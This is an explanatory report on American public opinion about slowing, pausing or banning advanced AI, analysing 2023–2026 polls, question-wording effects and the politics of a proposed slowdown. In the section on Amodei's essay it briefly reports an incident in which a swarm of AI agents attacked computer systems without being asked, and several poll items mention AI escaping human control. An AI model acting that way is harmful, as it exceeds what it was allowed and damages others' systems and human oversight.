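# Public support for slowing AI and its low priority among voters

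## What is the difference between supporting a slowdown and treating it as a priority?

In regular polls since 2023, most Americans have said they want companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) more slowly or more carefully, but far fewer seem to vote on that basis. In September 2026, 64% of US adults told AP-NORC, the joint polling center of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, that AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). When the polling firm Gallup asked that month for the country's most important problem, about 1% named technology of any kind.

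Someone can think both that AI is moving too fast and that the cost of living is the worst problem in the country. AP-NORC asked people about AI directly and offered them a few answers about its pace, while Gallup used an open-ended question, which respondents answer in their own words. Gallup's respondents also didn't have to choose between AI and other problems. Gallup (2026) records several problems per person, and its July percentages add up to 133, so AI would have counted even as someone's third answer.

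"Slowdown" means any deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development, whether companies choose it or a law imposes it. A pause is a narrower measure that temporarily halts a specific kind of development, such as training more powerful models.

### Four properties of an opinion

The word "support" runs together several things that survey researchers keep apart. Four of them matter for this subject.

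- Direction is the side a person takes. Someone who tells an interviewer that AI is moving too fast has given a direction and nothing more.
- Intensity is how strongly the person holds the view, whichever side it is on. Pollsters usually get at it with a scale running from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose".
- Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how heavily it weighs in political choices. Open-ended questions capture the first half of that. The second half shows up in what people do with their votes, money and time.
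- Stability is whether the person would give the same answer months or years later. Measuring it directly means going back to the same people, since a national total can hold steady while thousands of individuals trade places beneath it.

Denise, an invented voter, manages a school kitchen in Ohio. In September 2026 an interviewer asks her about the pace of AI. She says it is too fast, and she feels strongly about it because she has just watched a news report about AI systems breaking into computers. If the interviewer had first asked what worries her about the country, she would have mentioned grocery prices and then her mother's health insurance, but not AI. In November she picks a House candidate because of what he says about prices. She doesn't know his position on AI, which is to oppose any slowdown. By spring her son has found work at a data center, and when another pollster calls,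 she says the pace is about right.

In September, Denise's view had a clear direction and high intensity, but the issue had low salience for her and her view turned out to be unstable. AP-NORC would have counted her the same way as a neighbor who has held that view since 2023 and would abandon her own party over it. Salience can also be high when intensity is low. Denise's brother writes software and thinks about AI all day, but he has only a weak preference about how fast it should develop.

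### Why a small group can outweigh a large one

The neighbor belongs to what political scientists call an issue public, the minority of citizens who care enough about one issue to follow it and act on it. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that most people lack a connected set of political beliefs and at best belong to a few issue publics.

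According to Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, people who attach great personal importance to an issue, the members of its "issue public", think about it often. They see rival candidates as further apart on it and use it in choosing a president, and their views on it resist change over long periods. Most Americans belong to very few issue publics, and their interests, group loyalties and values determine which ones. Pollsters also record the views of people outside an issue public, such as Denise, but those views may have little effect on how they vote and may change more easily.

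A politician can lose votes by backing a slowdown even when most voters want one. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 60,000 want a slowdown, 10,000 want AI to go faster and the rest have no preference. If 1% of the first group would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who backs a slowdown gains 600 votes. If 10% of the second group would do so, the candidate also loses 1,000, for a net loss of 400. The effect depends on the size of each side multiplied by the share of it that would change its vote, and that share can easily differ tenfold between the two sides.

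The same calculation can also help the majority. If the committed share of slowdown supporters rises from 1% to 3%, the candidate gains 1,800 votes, even though nobody has changed sides. Widespread support can therefore have little political effect for years and then matter quite suddenly, so the 64% figure alone is a poor guide to what legislators will do.

A voter who cares about an issue also has to know which candidate stands where before it can affect their vote. Converse thought such knowledge spreads only when it is very simple. His example was the 1960 presidential election, when the fact that "The Democratic candidate is Catholic" reached almost the entire population and affected how even the least informed Protestants and Catholics behaved. In the years after the Second World War, vaguer cues about which party served which social class had not reached the least informed people.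 Denise would need a fact about as short as the one about the candidate's religion before her view of AI could affect her vote.

### Nonattitudes, panels and margins of error

Some survey answers reflect even less of an opinion than hers. A nonattitude is an answer that someone with no prior view gives on the spot, usually to be polite or helpful. Converse found signs of nonattitudes in interviews where researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side both times, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

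We would expect that result, 13 in 20, if 6 people in 20 held fixed views and the other 14 guessed, with half of the guessers matching by luck. That would mean about 70% of respondents were guessing, which is surely too high, since vague questions and honest changes of mind would also produce mismatches. By contrast, Converse estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept to the same side.

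Answers were steadiest on school desegregation and jobs, which affected people's own lives or groups they could picture, and least steady on the proper roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and utilities. Converse suspected that the ordinary citizen had never thought about that last question before the interview and would never think about it again except in another interview. AI policy could fall at either end of this range, because people can easily picture losing a job to a machine but not a limit on the training of new models.

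Survey answers that change can still reflect real opinions. The political scientist John Zaller argued in an influential account that people's survey answers largely echo what political leaders and the media tell them. He later wrote that he had understated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape, including ones that citizens may be unable to articulate when a pollster asks. For example, a person might change their answer about a six-month pause while consistently distrusting the technology industry.

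Poll results also depend on how the pollster finds respondents. Pollsters recruit probability panels by random selection, so they can calculate each person's chance of being invited. Opt-in panels consist of volunteers, who often answer surveys for small payments. Pollsters weight the volunteers' answers to match the population on age, education and similar traits, but this does not correct for traits they did not measure, such as an unusual interest in technology.

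A poll's margin of error is the most that chance in drawing the sample should shift its result, by convention 19 times in 20. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel and reported a margin of 2.9 percentage points, so the true figure behind its 64% could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 67%. The margin doesn't include errors from badly worded questions or from people answering without a real opinion.

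### From a six-month pause to a dispute with the president

Proposals to slow AI have changed since 2023. The first widely known one was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check them. The signatories said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general. No leading company paused, although by early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and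 the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

The institute's next big statement, on October 22, 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would have no set end date and would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The nonprofit Center for AI Safety put the number of signatures at more than 50,000 that autumn.

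Even people who signed the statement described it differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). If experts can read a single sentence in two ways, survey respondents who hear a similar one presumably can too.

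Until 2026, most of the pressure to slow AI came from outside the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. That changed in the summer of 2026. In early June, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, proposed that leading developers work out a coordinated way to slow or temporarily pause development. OpenAI argued for a different approach that same week, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the US government to back an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. By then, OpenAI had moved closer to supporting a slowdown. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had discussed the need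 to slow development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company, then common standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and finally agreements with authoritarian governments. He did not want to halt model training,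 and he thought the 2023 pause idea had made little sense at the time because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the general direction within nine hours, but wonders whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. It could mean a six-month halt to training, an open-ended prohibition or a somewhat slower rate of progress, and a person who tells AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast has not chosen among them.

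President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying he wanted to keep America's lead over China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters on September 13, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium for the same reason. On September 14, Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who also considers the risks overblown.

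The argument about China has some force even on Amodei's terms, because he accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals allowed, or those rivals would pull ahead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, raised a second objection. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he suspected the companies of seeking rules that would hinder newer competitors, and told them that they needed nobody's permission to slow down. The companies replied with the argument in the employees' petition, that whoever slows down alone loses ground to everyone else. But Altman accepted part of Sacks's point, saying that OpenAI could begin safety work without waiting for legislation (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

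All this happened less than two months before the midterm elections of November 3, and AP-NORC began interviewing only 12 days after Amodei's essay appeared. Trump's opposition was the kind of short, plain cue that Converse had in mind. Voters had no equally simple cue in favor of a slowdown, and its best-known advocates were company executives, who were not on any ballot. Some members of Congress wanted action, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, but neither party had adopted a slowdown as its position.

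## How many Americans want AI slowed, paused or banned?

Roughly 60% to 70% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Similar shares support a temporary pause on the most powerful systems, or object to companies building superintelligence under current conditions. But only about 30% say nobody should ever develop superintelligence, and only about 20% prefer a halt when mandatory safety standards are the alternative.

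### Is AI moving too fast?

The mildest poll questions are only about how fast AI is developing. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said it was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Labow reports that majorities of both parties chose "too fast", with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

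Other pollsters had asked nearly the same question earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said so in February, while 2% said AI was advancing too slowly. Chatbot use was growing at the same time (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026), so unease about the pace hadn't kept people from using the technology. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works for Democrats, got 57% in March. YouGov (2026) got 71% in early May, and YouGov (2026) got 65% three weeks later with a slightly different question. *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) gives the later sample as 1,604 adult citizens.

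Some of that spread comes from people without an opinion. About 15% of respondents told Pew and Blue Rose that they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll and the first YouGov poll picked one of the three answers about pace. Without the people who gave no view, the share saying "too fast" becomes 75% for Pew, 74% and 71% for the two YouGov polls, 67% for Blue Rose and 65% for AP-NORC. AP-NORC's figure is then the lowest, mainly, it seems, because fewer Republicans said "too fast" than in the YouGov polls, where 66% to 68% of them did. AP-NORC was also the only one of these pollsters to interview people after Trump had rejected a slowdown.

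Ipsos asked more directly about a slowdown in March 2026, when 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to a memo by Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group. But when the consultancy Public First let people choose in 2023 between accelerating AI development, slowing it and continuing at around the same pace, only 33% chose to slow it. Another 39% preferred the existing pace and 11% wanted to accelerate, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of that year's surveys. Opinion may have changed since then, and some people may dislike the pace but not want anyone to interfere with it.

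People who say AI is moving too fast have different worries. A Minnesota truck driver quoted by Ortutay and Sanders fears for his job and imagines self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Some people who think AI is moving too fast are also not pessimistic about its future. They made up at least 16% of respondents in the Blue Rose Research surveys, where 57% thought AI was moving too fast but only 41% were pessimistic.

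### Care against speed

Larger majorities favor slow development when people must choose between care and speed. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business*. The other 23% wanted companies to move quickly, even if that led to mistakes.

In December 2025, Fox News gave registered voters a better argument for speed, asking whether they preferred a careful approach to AI, to manage the risks, or rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 still chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*).

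Gallup's 2025 version of the question comes closest to a real policy choice. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development at the cost of fewer rules. Yet 79% in the same survey said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have held both views, so most Americans accepted some delay while also wanting to stay ahead, which is Trump's reason for refusing a slowdown.

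All three questions make the cautious answer easy to choose, though. Hardly anyone likes mistakes, and choosing caution doesn't show how long a delay a person would accept. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep. The majority was smaller when pollsters mentioned strict regulation. In August 2026, 59% said AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks, and 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

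People who want more care with AI also disagree about who should oversee it. Balara found that in the December poll, 28% of voters would leave oversight to the technology industry, 26% to state governments and 24% to Congress. Advocates of a slowdown at the AI companies think it needs international agreement. In May 2026, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently, according to Fox News (2026).

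### A temporary pause

A pause is a bigger request, because companies would have to stop some of their work. The open letter of March 2023 gave pollsters a concrete proposal to ask about, and AI Impacts lists the results. In one YouGov poll that year, 58% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 23% opposed it. In another, 56% were in favor and 20% against. Support was somewhat lower, 51% to 25%, when the research group Rethink Priorities first showed people arguments from both sides. When the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious path for AI, asked about a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research, 49% supported it and 25% opposed it.

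Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in the summer of 2025, 67% of adults favored a temporary pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, lasting until "stronger regulations are in place"; 16% opposed it. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that support has grown since 2023, because the questions differ. The 2025 question has no six-month limit, concerns much more capable systems, and begins with the statement that "some experts" have proposed the idea, which may add to its appeal.

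The communications firm Bryson Gillette got a similar result that autumn in a survey for the Future of Life Institute. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, and nearly three-quarters favored slow, heavily regulated development.

In a September 2026 poll, 68% of US voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams. The bill proposed both an AI pause and a ban on superintelligence, and the figure doesn't show how many of its supporters wanted the pause, how many wanted the ban and how many wanted Congress to do something.

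The best evidence on that point is a June 2026 survey of likely voters, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute described three policies and put them to voters in pairs:

- No regulation would leave responsibility for illegal activity with the people who use AI.
- Mandatory standards would require companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as AI helping someone make bioweapons or escaping human control.
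- What the institute called a ban would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which makes it a pause in the sense used here.

Respondents preferred the pause to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to the pause by 66% to 21%. So at least two-thirds of the people who chose the pause over no regulation did not choose it over mandatory standards. Most of the pause's supporters apparently wanted some protection and chose the pause when nothing milder was available.

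That reading has a weakness. Standards that prevent AI from escaping human control would achieve nearly everything a pause is meant to, without the delay, but nobody told respondents that researchers don't yet know how to guarantee such control. The institute also has a stake in the middle option. Its director, Daniel Colson, told TIME in 2024 that people thought stopping AI wasn't an option and giving the industry free rein was risky, and that they wanted "some third way". CBS News doesn't have that stake, but its report on a September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), similarly concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Standards can also slow development if companies have to pass tests before they release a model.

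### No superintelligence, for now or ever

The strongest calls for limits concern superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette asked about "superhuman AI" after telling respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should ever develop it or that development should wait until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Only 16% were content with companies developing it as they normally would or wanted it as fast as possible.

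The 64% combines about 30% of adults who chose "never" and about 34% who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. Many people saw both sides, with two-thirds saying that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build it and two-thirds saying that the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. Whatever their own preference, two-thirds also expected companies to build it eventually.

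Among people who knew most about what current AI systems can do, 72% wanted to delay building superhuman AI or never build it, compared with 49% of those who knew least, so ignorance doesn't explain the caution. People who worked in technology or called themselves experts were more willing to go ahead, so the link between knowledge and caution depends on whether knowledge is measured by test scores or by what people say about themselves.

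A year later the same firm asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% were opposed and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system. The two surveys covered different populations, and the earlier one let people make their opposition conditional, so the drop from 64% to 58% doesn't show that opposition weakened.

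In one poll, 82% of people agreed with a statement from the AI Policy Institute that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed. But people could agree without giving anything up, and it is hard to argue for building something nobody can control.

Few of these people seem to be motivated by a belief that catastrophe is certain. In YouGov's poll of May and June 2026, only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, and 50% disagreed.

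### Does support fall as the request becomes more drastic?

The table lists the main polls from the mildest request to the strongest. "Cautious" is the share of respondents who favored slowing, pausing or waiting.

| Poll and date | Sponsor | Sample | Question | Cautious | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, Feb. 2026 | Pew | US adults | Pace of AI | 63% too quickly | 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
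| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Blue Rose | 6,594 people | Pace of AI | 57% too fast | 26% right, 2% too slow, 15% not sure |
| YouGov, May 9–11, 2026 | The Economist | US adults | Pace of AI | 71% too fast | 27% about right, 2% too slow |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1, 2026 | The Economist | 1,604 adult citizens | Pace of AI | 65% too quickly | 22% about right, 1% too slowly |
| AP-NORC, Sept. 24–28, 2026, in Labow | AP and NORC | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI in the US | 64% too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slow |
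| Harris, May 2025, in Axios | Axios and Harris | US public | Slowly and right, or quickly with mistakes | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, Dec. 12–15, 2025, in Balara | Fox News | 1,001 registered voters | Careful, or rapid to stay ahead of China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Gallup, 2025, in Vigers and Lall | Special Competitive Studies Project | US adults | Keep safety rules even if slower, or maximum speed | 80% | 9% speed, 11% unsure |
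| YouGov, 2023, in AI Impacts | YouGov | US public | Six-month pause on some AI development | 58% | 23% oppose |
| Verasight, July 30–Aug. 4, 2025 | Verasight | 1,509 adults | Pause on AI that outperforms humans, until stronger rules | 67% | 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 2026 | Itself (advocacy) | 1,007 likely voters | Halt until proven safe, or no regulation | 63% | 17% no regulation, 20% not sure |
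| Same survey | Same | Same | Halt until proven safe, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% standards, 13% not sure |
| Bryson Gillette, Sept. 29–Oct. 5, 2025 | Future of Life Institute (advocacy) | 2,000 adults | How to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until safe, or never | 16% go ahead, 16% in between |
| Bryson Gillette, late Sept. 2026, in Mousicos | Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose | – |

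Nearly as many Americans support a conditional ban on superintelligence as say AI is developing too fast. If people were weighing each proposal on its merits, we would expect a bigger difference. Most respondents probably want caution in general and express that by agreeing with whichever proposal they are asked about. If so, their answers are good evidence that they want caution, but much weaker evidence that they support any particular policy.

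How pollsters recruit people seems to make little difference to the results. Pew, AP-NORC and Gallup use probability panels, and Fox News draws voters at random from a national voter file. The majorities in their polls are about as large as those in polls that use opt-in panels.

Advocacy groups don't always report the highest numbers. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute found less support for a legally enforced pause than YouGov found for a six-month one, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute found slightly less support for a pause than Verasight did. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works to keep the United States ahead in AI, yet 80% of respondents in their poll put safety rules before speed. Sponsors influence results more through the questions they choose. When the AI Policy Institute asked in 2023 whether to slow down or speed up, 72% wanted to slow down. When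 Public First also offered the option of keeping the existing pace, less than half that share chose slowing down. AI Impacts warns that both organizations may have had agendas.

### Age and sex

Women are more cautious than men. In June 2026, 65% of women and 47% of men told the AI Policy Institute that they were more concerned than excited about AI. In Bryson Gillette's survey, men made up 66% of those who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead.

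Older people are usually more cautious too, but the pattern is less regular. In May 2026, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults under 30, according to YouGov. In the Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers preferred slow development, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials, the least cautious generation, Axios reports. Fox News found the reverse, with voters under 30 more likely than those 65 and over to favor a careful approach. Its question was the one that mentioned China, which may matter more to older voters.

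## How much do the results depend on the wording of the question?

Wording can change the size of the majority for caution by 20 points or more, but it seldom changes which side is larger. In April 2023, support for a six-month pause ranged from 51% to 69% and opposition from 13% to 25%, depending on the pollster and how the question was asked. One of those polls included a split-sample experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to different wordings, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. Most of the other evidence compares separate polls, which also differ in date, sample and topic.

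### Five versions of the pause question

On April 3, soon after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults whether they supported a pause on AI. It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Forty-one percent strongly supported a pause and another 28% somewhat supported it.

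A few days later, YouGov ran an experiment with 1,000 adult citizens to find out whether that introduction had swayed the answers. Some were asked only whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Others got the original wording. The rest got the original wording plus a reply from critics, who said that the letter overstated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial research.

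On April 14, Rethink Priorities tested a version of the question designed to put less pressure on people to agree. The new wording replaced "more than 1,000" technology leaders with "some", added a short opposing view from "other technology leaders", and let people say they were neutral (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*). Elsey and Moss surveyed 2,444 adults from an opt-in panel and used a statistical model to estimate the views of the whole population. They estimated that 51% were in favor, 25% were opposed, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. They give YouGov's results as 58–61% support and 19–23% opposition, within a point of the figures YouGov published.

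| Version | Support | Oppose | Took no side | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 3: leaders and their fears | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, April 7–11: bare question | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, April 7–11: leaders and their fears | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, April 7–11: leaders, fears and critics | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, April 14: "some" leaders, "other" leaders, neutral option | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

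In YouGov's experiment, support varied little with the wording. Naming the technology leaders and their fears raised support by 4 points, and adding the critics lowered it by 1 point. But only about 330 people got each version, so chance alone could produce a gap of 7 or 8 points. The experiment rules out a very large effect from naming the leaders, but a modest effect is still possible.

The gap was bigger between two polls with identical wording, with support at 69% on April 3 and 61% a few days later. News of the letter may have faded, and the first poll covered all adults while the second covered only citizens. YouGov also changed the question order, so people in the second poll had already answered questions about how humanity might end. But that should, if anything, have increased support for a pause.

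Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral wording may explain their lower figure. The "neutral" answer option alone can't explain much of the difference, because the share of respondents who took no side was only 3 or 4 points higher than in YouGov's experiment. Most of the people who chose "neutral" would probably have told YouGov they weren't sure. The balance among people who did take a side differed more, which could be due to the wording or the different panel.

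Pollsters can get quite different results even with nearly the same wording. Elsey and Moss also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and 70% said yes. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January 2023 and found 55% in favor. The 9-point gap between Rethink Priorities and YouGov is smaller than that 15-point difference. The cautious reading is that in spring 2023 about half of Americans supported a pause, a quarter opposed it and a quarter took no side.

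### Agreeing with whatever is on offer

Agreement bias is the tendency to accept a statement regardless of its content. Agreeing is polite and takes less effort than thinking of an objection. In 1974 the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, tested this with an item on women in politics. Some respondents agreed or disagreed with a single statement, while others chose between two opposing ones. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported in their standard book on survey questions that the format changed the answers. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) found that the effect generally held up when the survey repeated the test in 1982.

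Agree-or-disagree questions also give less reliable answers than questions whose answer choices describe the opinion itself, according to *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005). Questions that ask whether AI is moving "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" are of the second kind. They give people no statement to agree with, so agreement bias can't explain the majorities who answer "too fast".

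Question wording may well account for part of the highest figures in AI polling. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey included three statements to agree or disagree with, and 82% to 86% agreed with each. The most popular was that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", which respondents can support without giving anything up. Another combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, so neither answer fits a person who sees the risk but distrusts Congress.

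In the same survey, the institute presented other proposals with arguments from supporters and critics. Support for those was between 55% and 71% (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026). Because the proposals differ, the gap is not a clean measure of agreement bias, but it is in the direction that bias would produce.

Researchers can partly correct for the bias toward agreeing by including a statement that points the other way. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI by averaging responses to three statements, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Two statements favor a slowdown and one opposes it, so the scores on the opposing one are reversed. Someone who strongly agrees with all three therefore gets 7, 7 and 1. The average is 5, which is still above the midpoint of 4, so some of the bias remains. The study's scale for banning advanced AI has no opposing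 statement, so someone who strongly agrees with everything on it would score 7.

### People who have no view

Some people will give an opinion on a law that doesn't exist. The political scientist George Bishop asked people whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had made up. A third of respondents took a firm position, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a short article. Schuman and Presser got similar results with real bills so obscure that hardly anyone could have known about them. In both cases, the share with an opinion fell to about one in ten when interviewers first told people they could say they had none. *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010) describes a later study in which a significant minority again answered policy questions despite having only a very vague idea of the issue.

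AI is real, and most people have heard of it. But a six-month pause on training certain models is closer to one of those obscure bills, and Elsey and Moss themselves worried about collecting "pseudo-opinions", Bishop's term for the answers people give about such topics.

An invented example shows how much leaving out an "unsure" option can change a poll's result. Of 100 people, 40 favor a pause, 15 oppose it and 45 have no view. Without an "unsure" option, the 45 have to choose, and 60% of them agree to the pause because agreeing is easier. That adds 27 supporters and 18 opponents, so the pollster reports that the public backs a pause by 67 to 33.

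The headline result of 67 to 33 exaggerates how many people support a pause, since only 40 of the 100 do, but not how lopsided opinion is, because 73% of the 55 people who had a view were in favor. However, a pollster could get the same result from an evenly divided public. If 20 people were in favor, 20 were opposed and 60 had no view, 47 of those 60, or 78%, would have to agree. That is a lot to expect from politeness alone, but nobody could rule it out from the published result.

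Two polls suggest that some unsure people choose speed over caution when they can't answer "unsure". The 2025 Harris poll that Axios reported had no such option, while a Gallup poll on a similar trade-off did. About the same share chose caution in both, but 23% chose speed in the Harris poll and only 9% in Gallup's. This is weak evidence because the questions weren't identical. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), which draws practical lessons from Schuman and Presser, recommends a "don't know" option whenever a pollster wants informed opinions.

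### Choices that make speed sound reckless

In the Harris poll, choosing speed also meant accepting mistakes. The poll had no option for people who think companies can be both quick and careful, or that delay would cause deaths by holding up new medicines. Surprisingly, nearly a quarter of respondents still chose speed.

Several of the 2023 questions that AI Impacts collected are similarly slanted. In one, 82% wanted to go "slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. In another, three-quarters thought unchecked AI development was a bigger risk than government regulation slowing it down. Data for Progress, a polling group, instead gave respondents one message in favor of slowing AI and one against. More respondents still sided with slowing AI, but only by 56% to 35%.

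Leaving out a middle answer may have an even larger effect. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked a question with no middle answer, and 72% chose slowing down. When Public First offered a middle answer, 33% chose slowing down and 39% chose keeping the existing pace, which also adds up to 72%. The exact match is partly luck, since the surveys used different samples and wording, but it suggests that many people in the AI Policy Institute's 72% opposed speeding up without particularly wanting to slow down.

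Offering a middle answer makes less difference when pollsters ask about the current pace. In December 2025, about 80% of voters told Fox News they preferred a careful approach to a rapid one. A month later, Fox News asked whether the use of AI was moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace. Sixty percent said too quickly, about 30% said the pace was right and 6% said too slowly. The cautious share was 20 points lower than in December but still a majority. People seem more willing to say that AI is moving too fast than to choose a slowdown over the present course.

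The alternative on offer can also change which side wins. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute gave voters a choice between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI rules, and the ban won by 57% to 21%. An identically worded ban lost by 47% to 38% when the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails. The guardrails included job protections such as worker retraining, which made that option especially attractive. Similarly, voters prefer a pause to no regulation but prefer mandatory standards to a pause. These answers aren't mistakes or signs of bias, but a reader who sees only one of the two pairings will get the wrong idea of what voters want.

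### China and other costs

The most common argument against a slowdown is that it would let China take the lead, so a fair question should probably mention it. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for limits on rapid AI development fell from 66% to 50%, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%.

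The same people answered both times, so differences between samples can't explain the change. But after several questions about the Chinese Communist Party, they could probably guess what answer the pollster had in mind, and some may have given it for that reason. The argument's true effect could therefore be smaller than 16 points, and even with those earlier questions, speed didn't win the most support.

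A brief mention of China seems to affect the results much less. Results were almost the same for the December 2025 Fox News question, which mentioned China, and one about priorities for regulation five months later, which did not. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 80% put protecting the public first and 19% put promoting innovation first.

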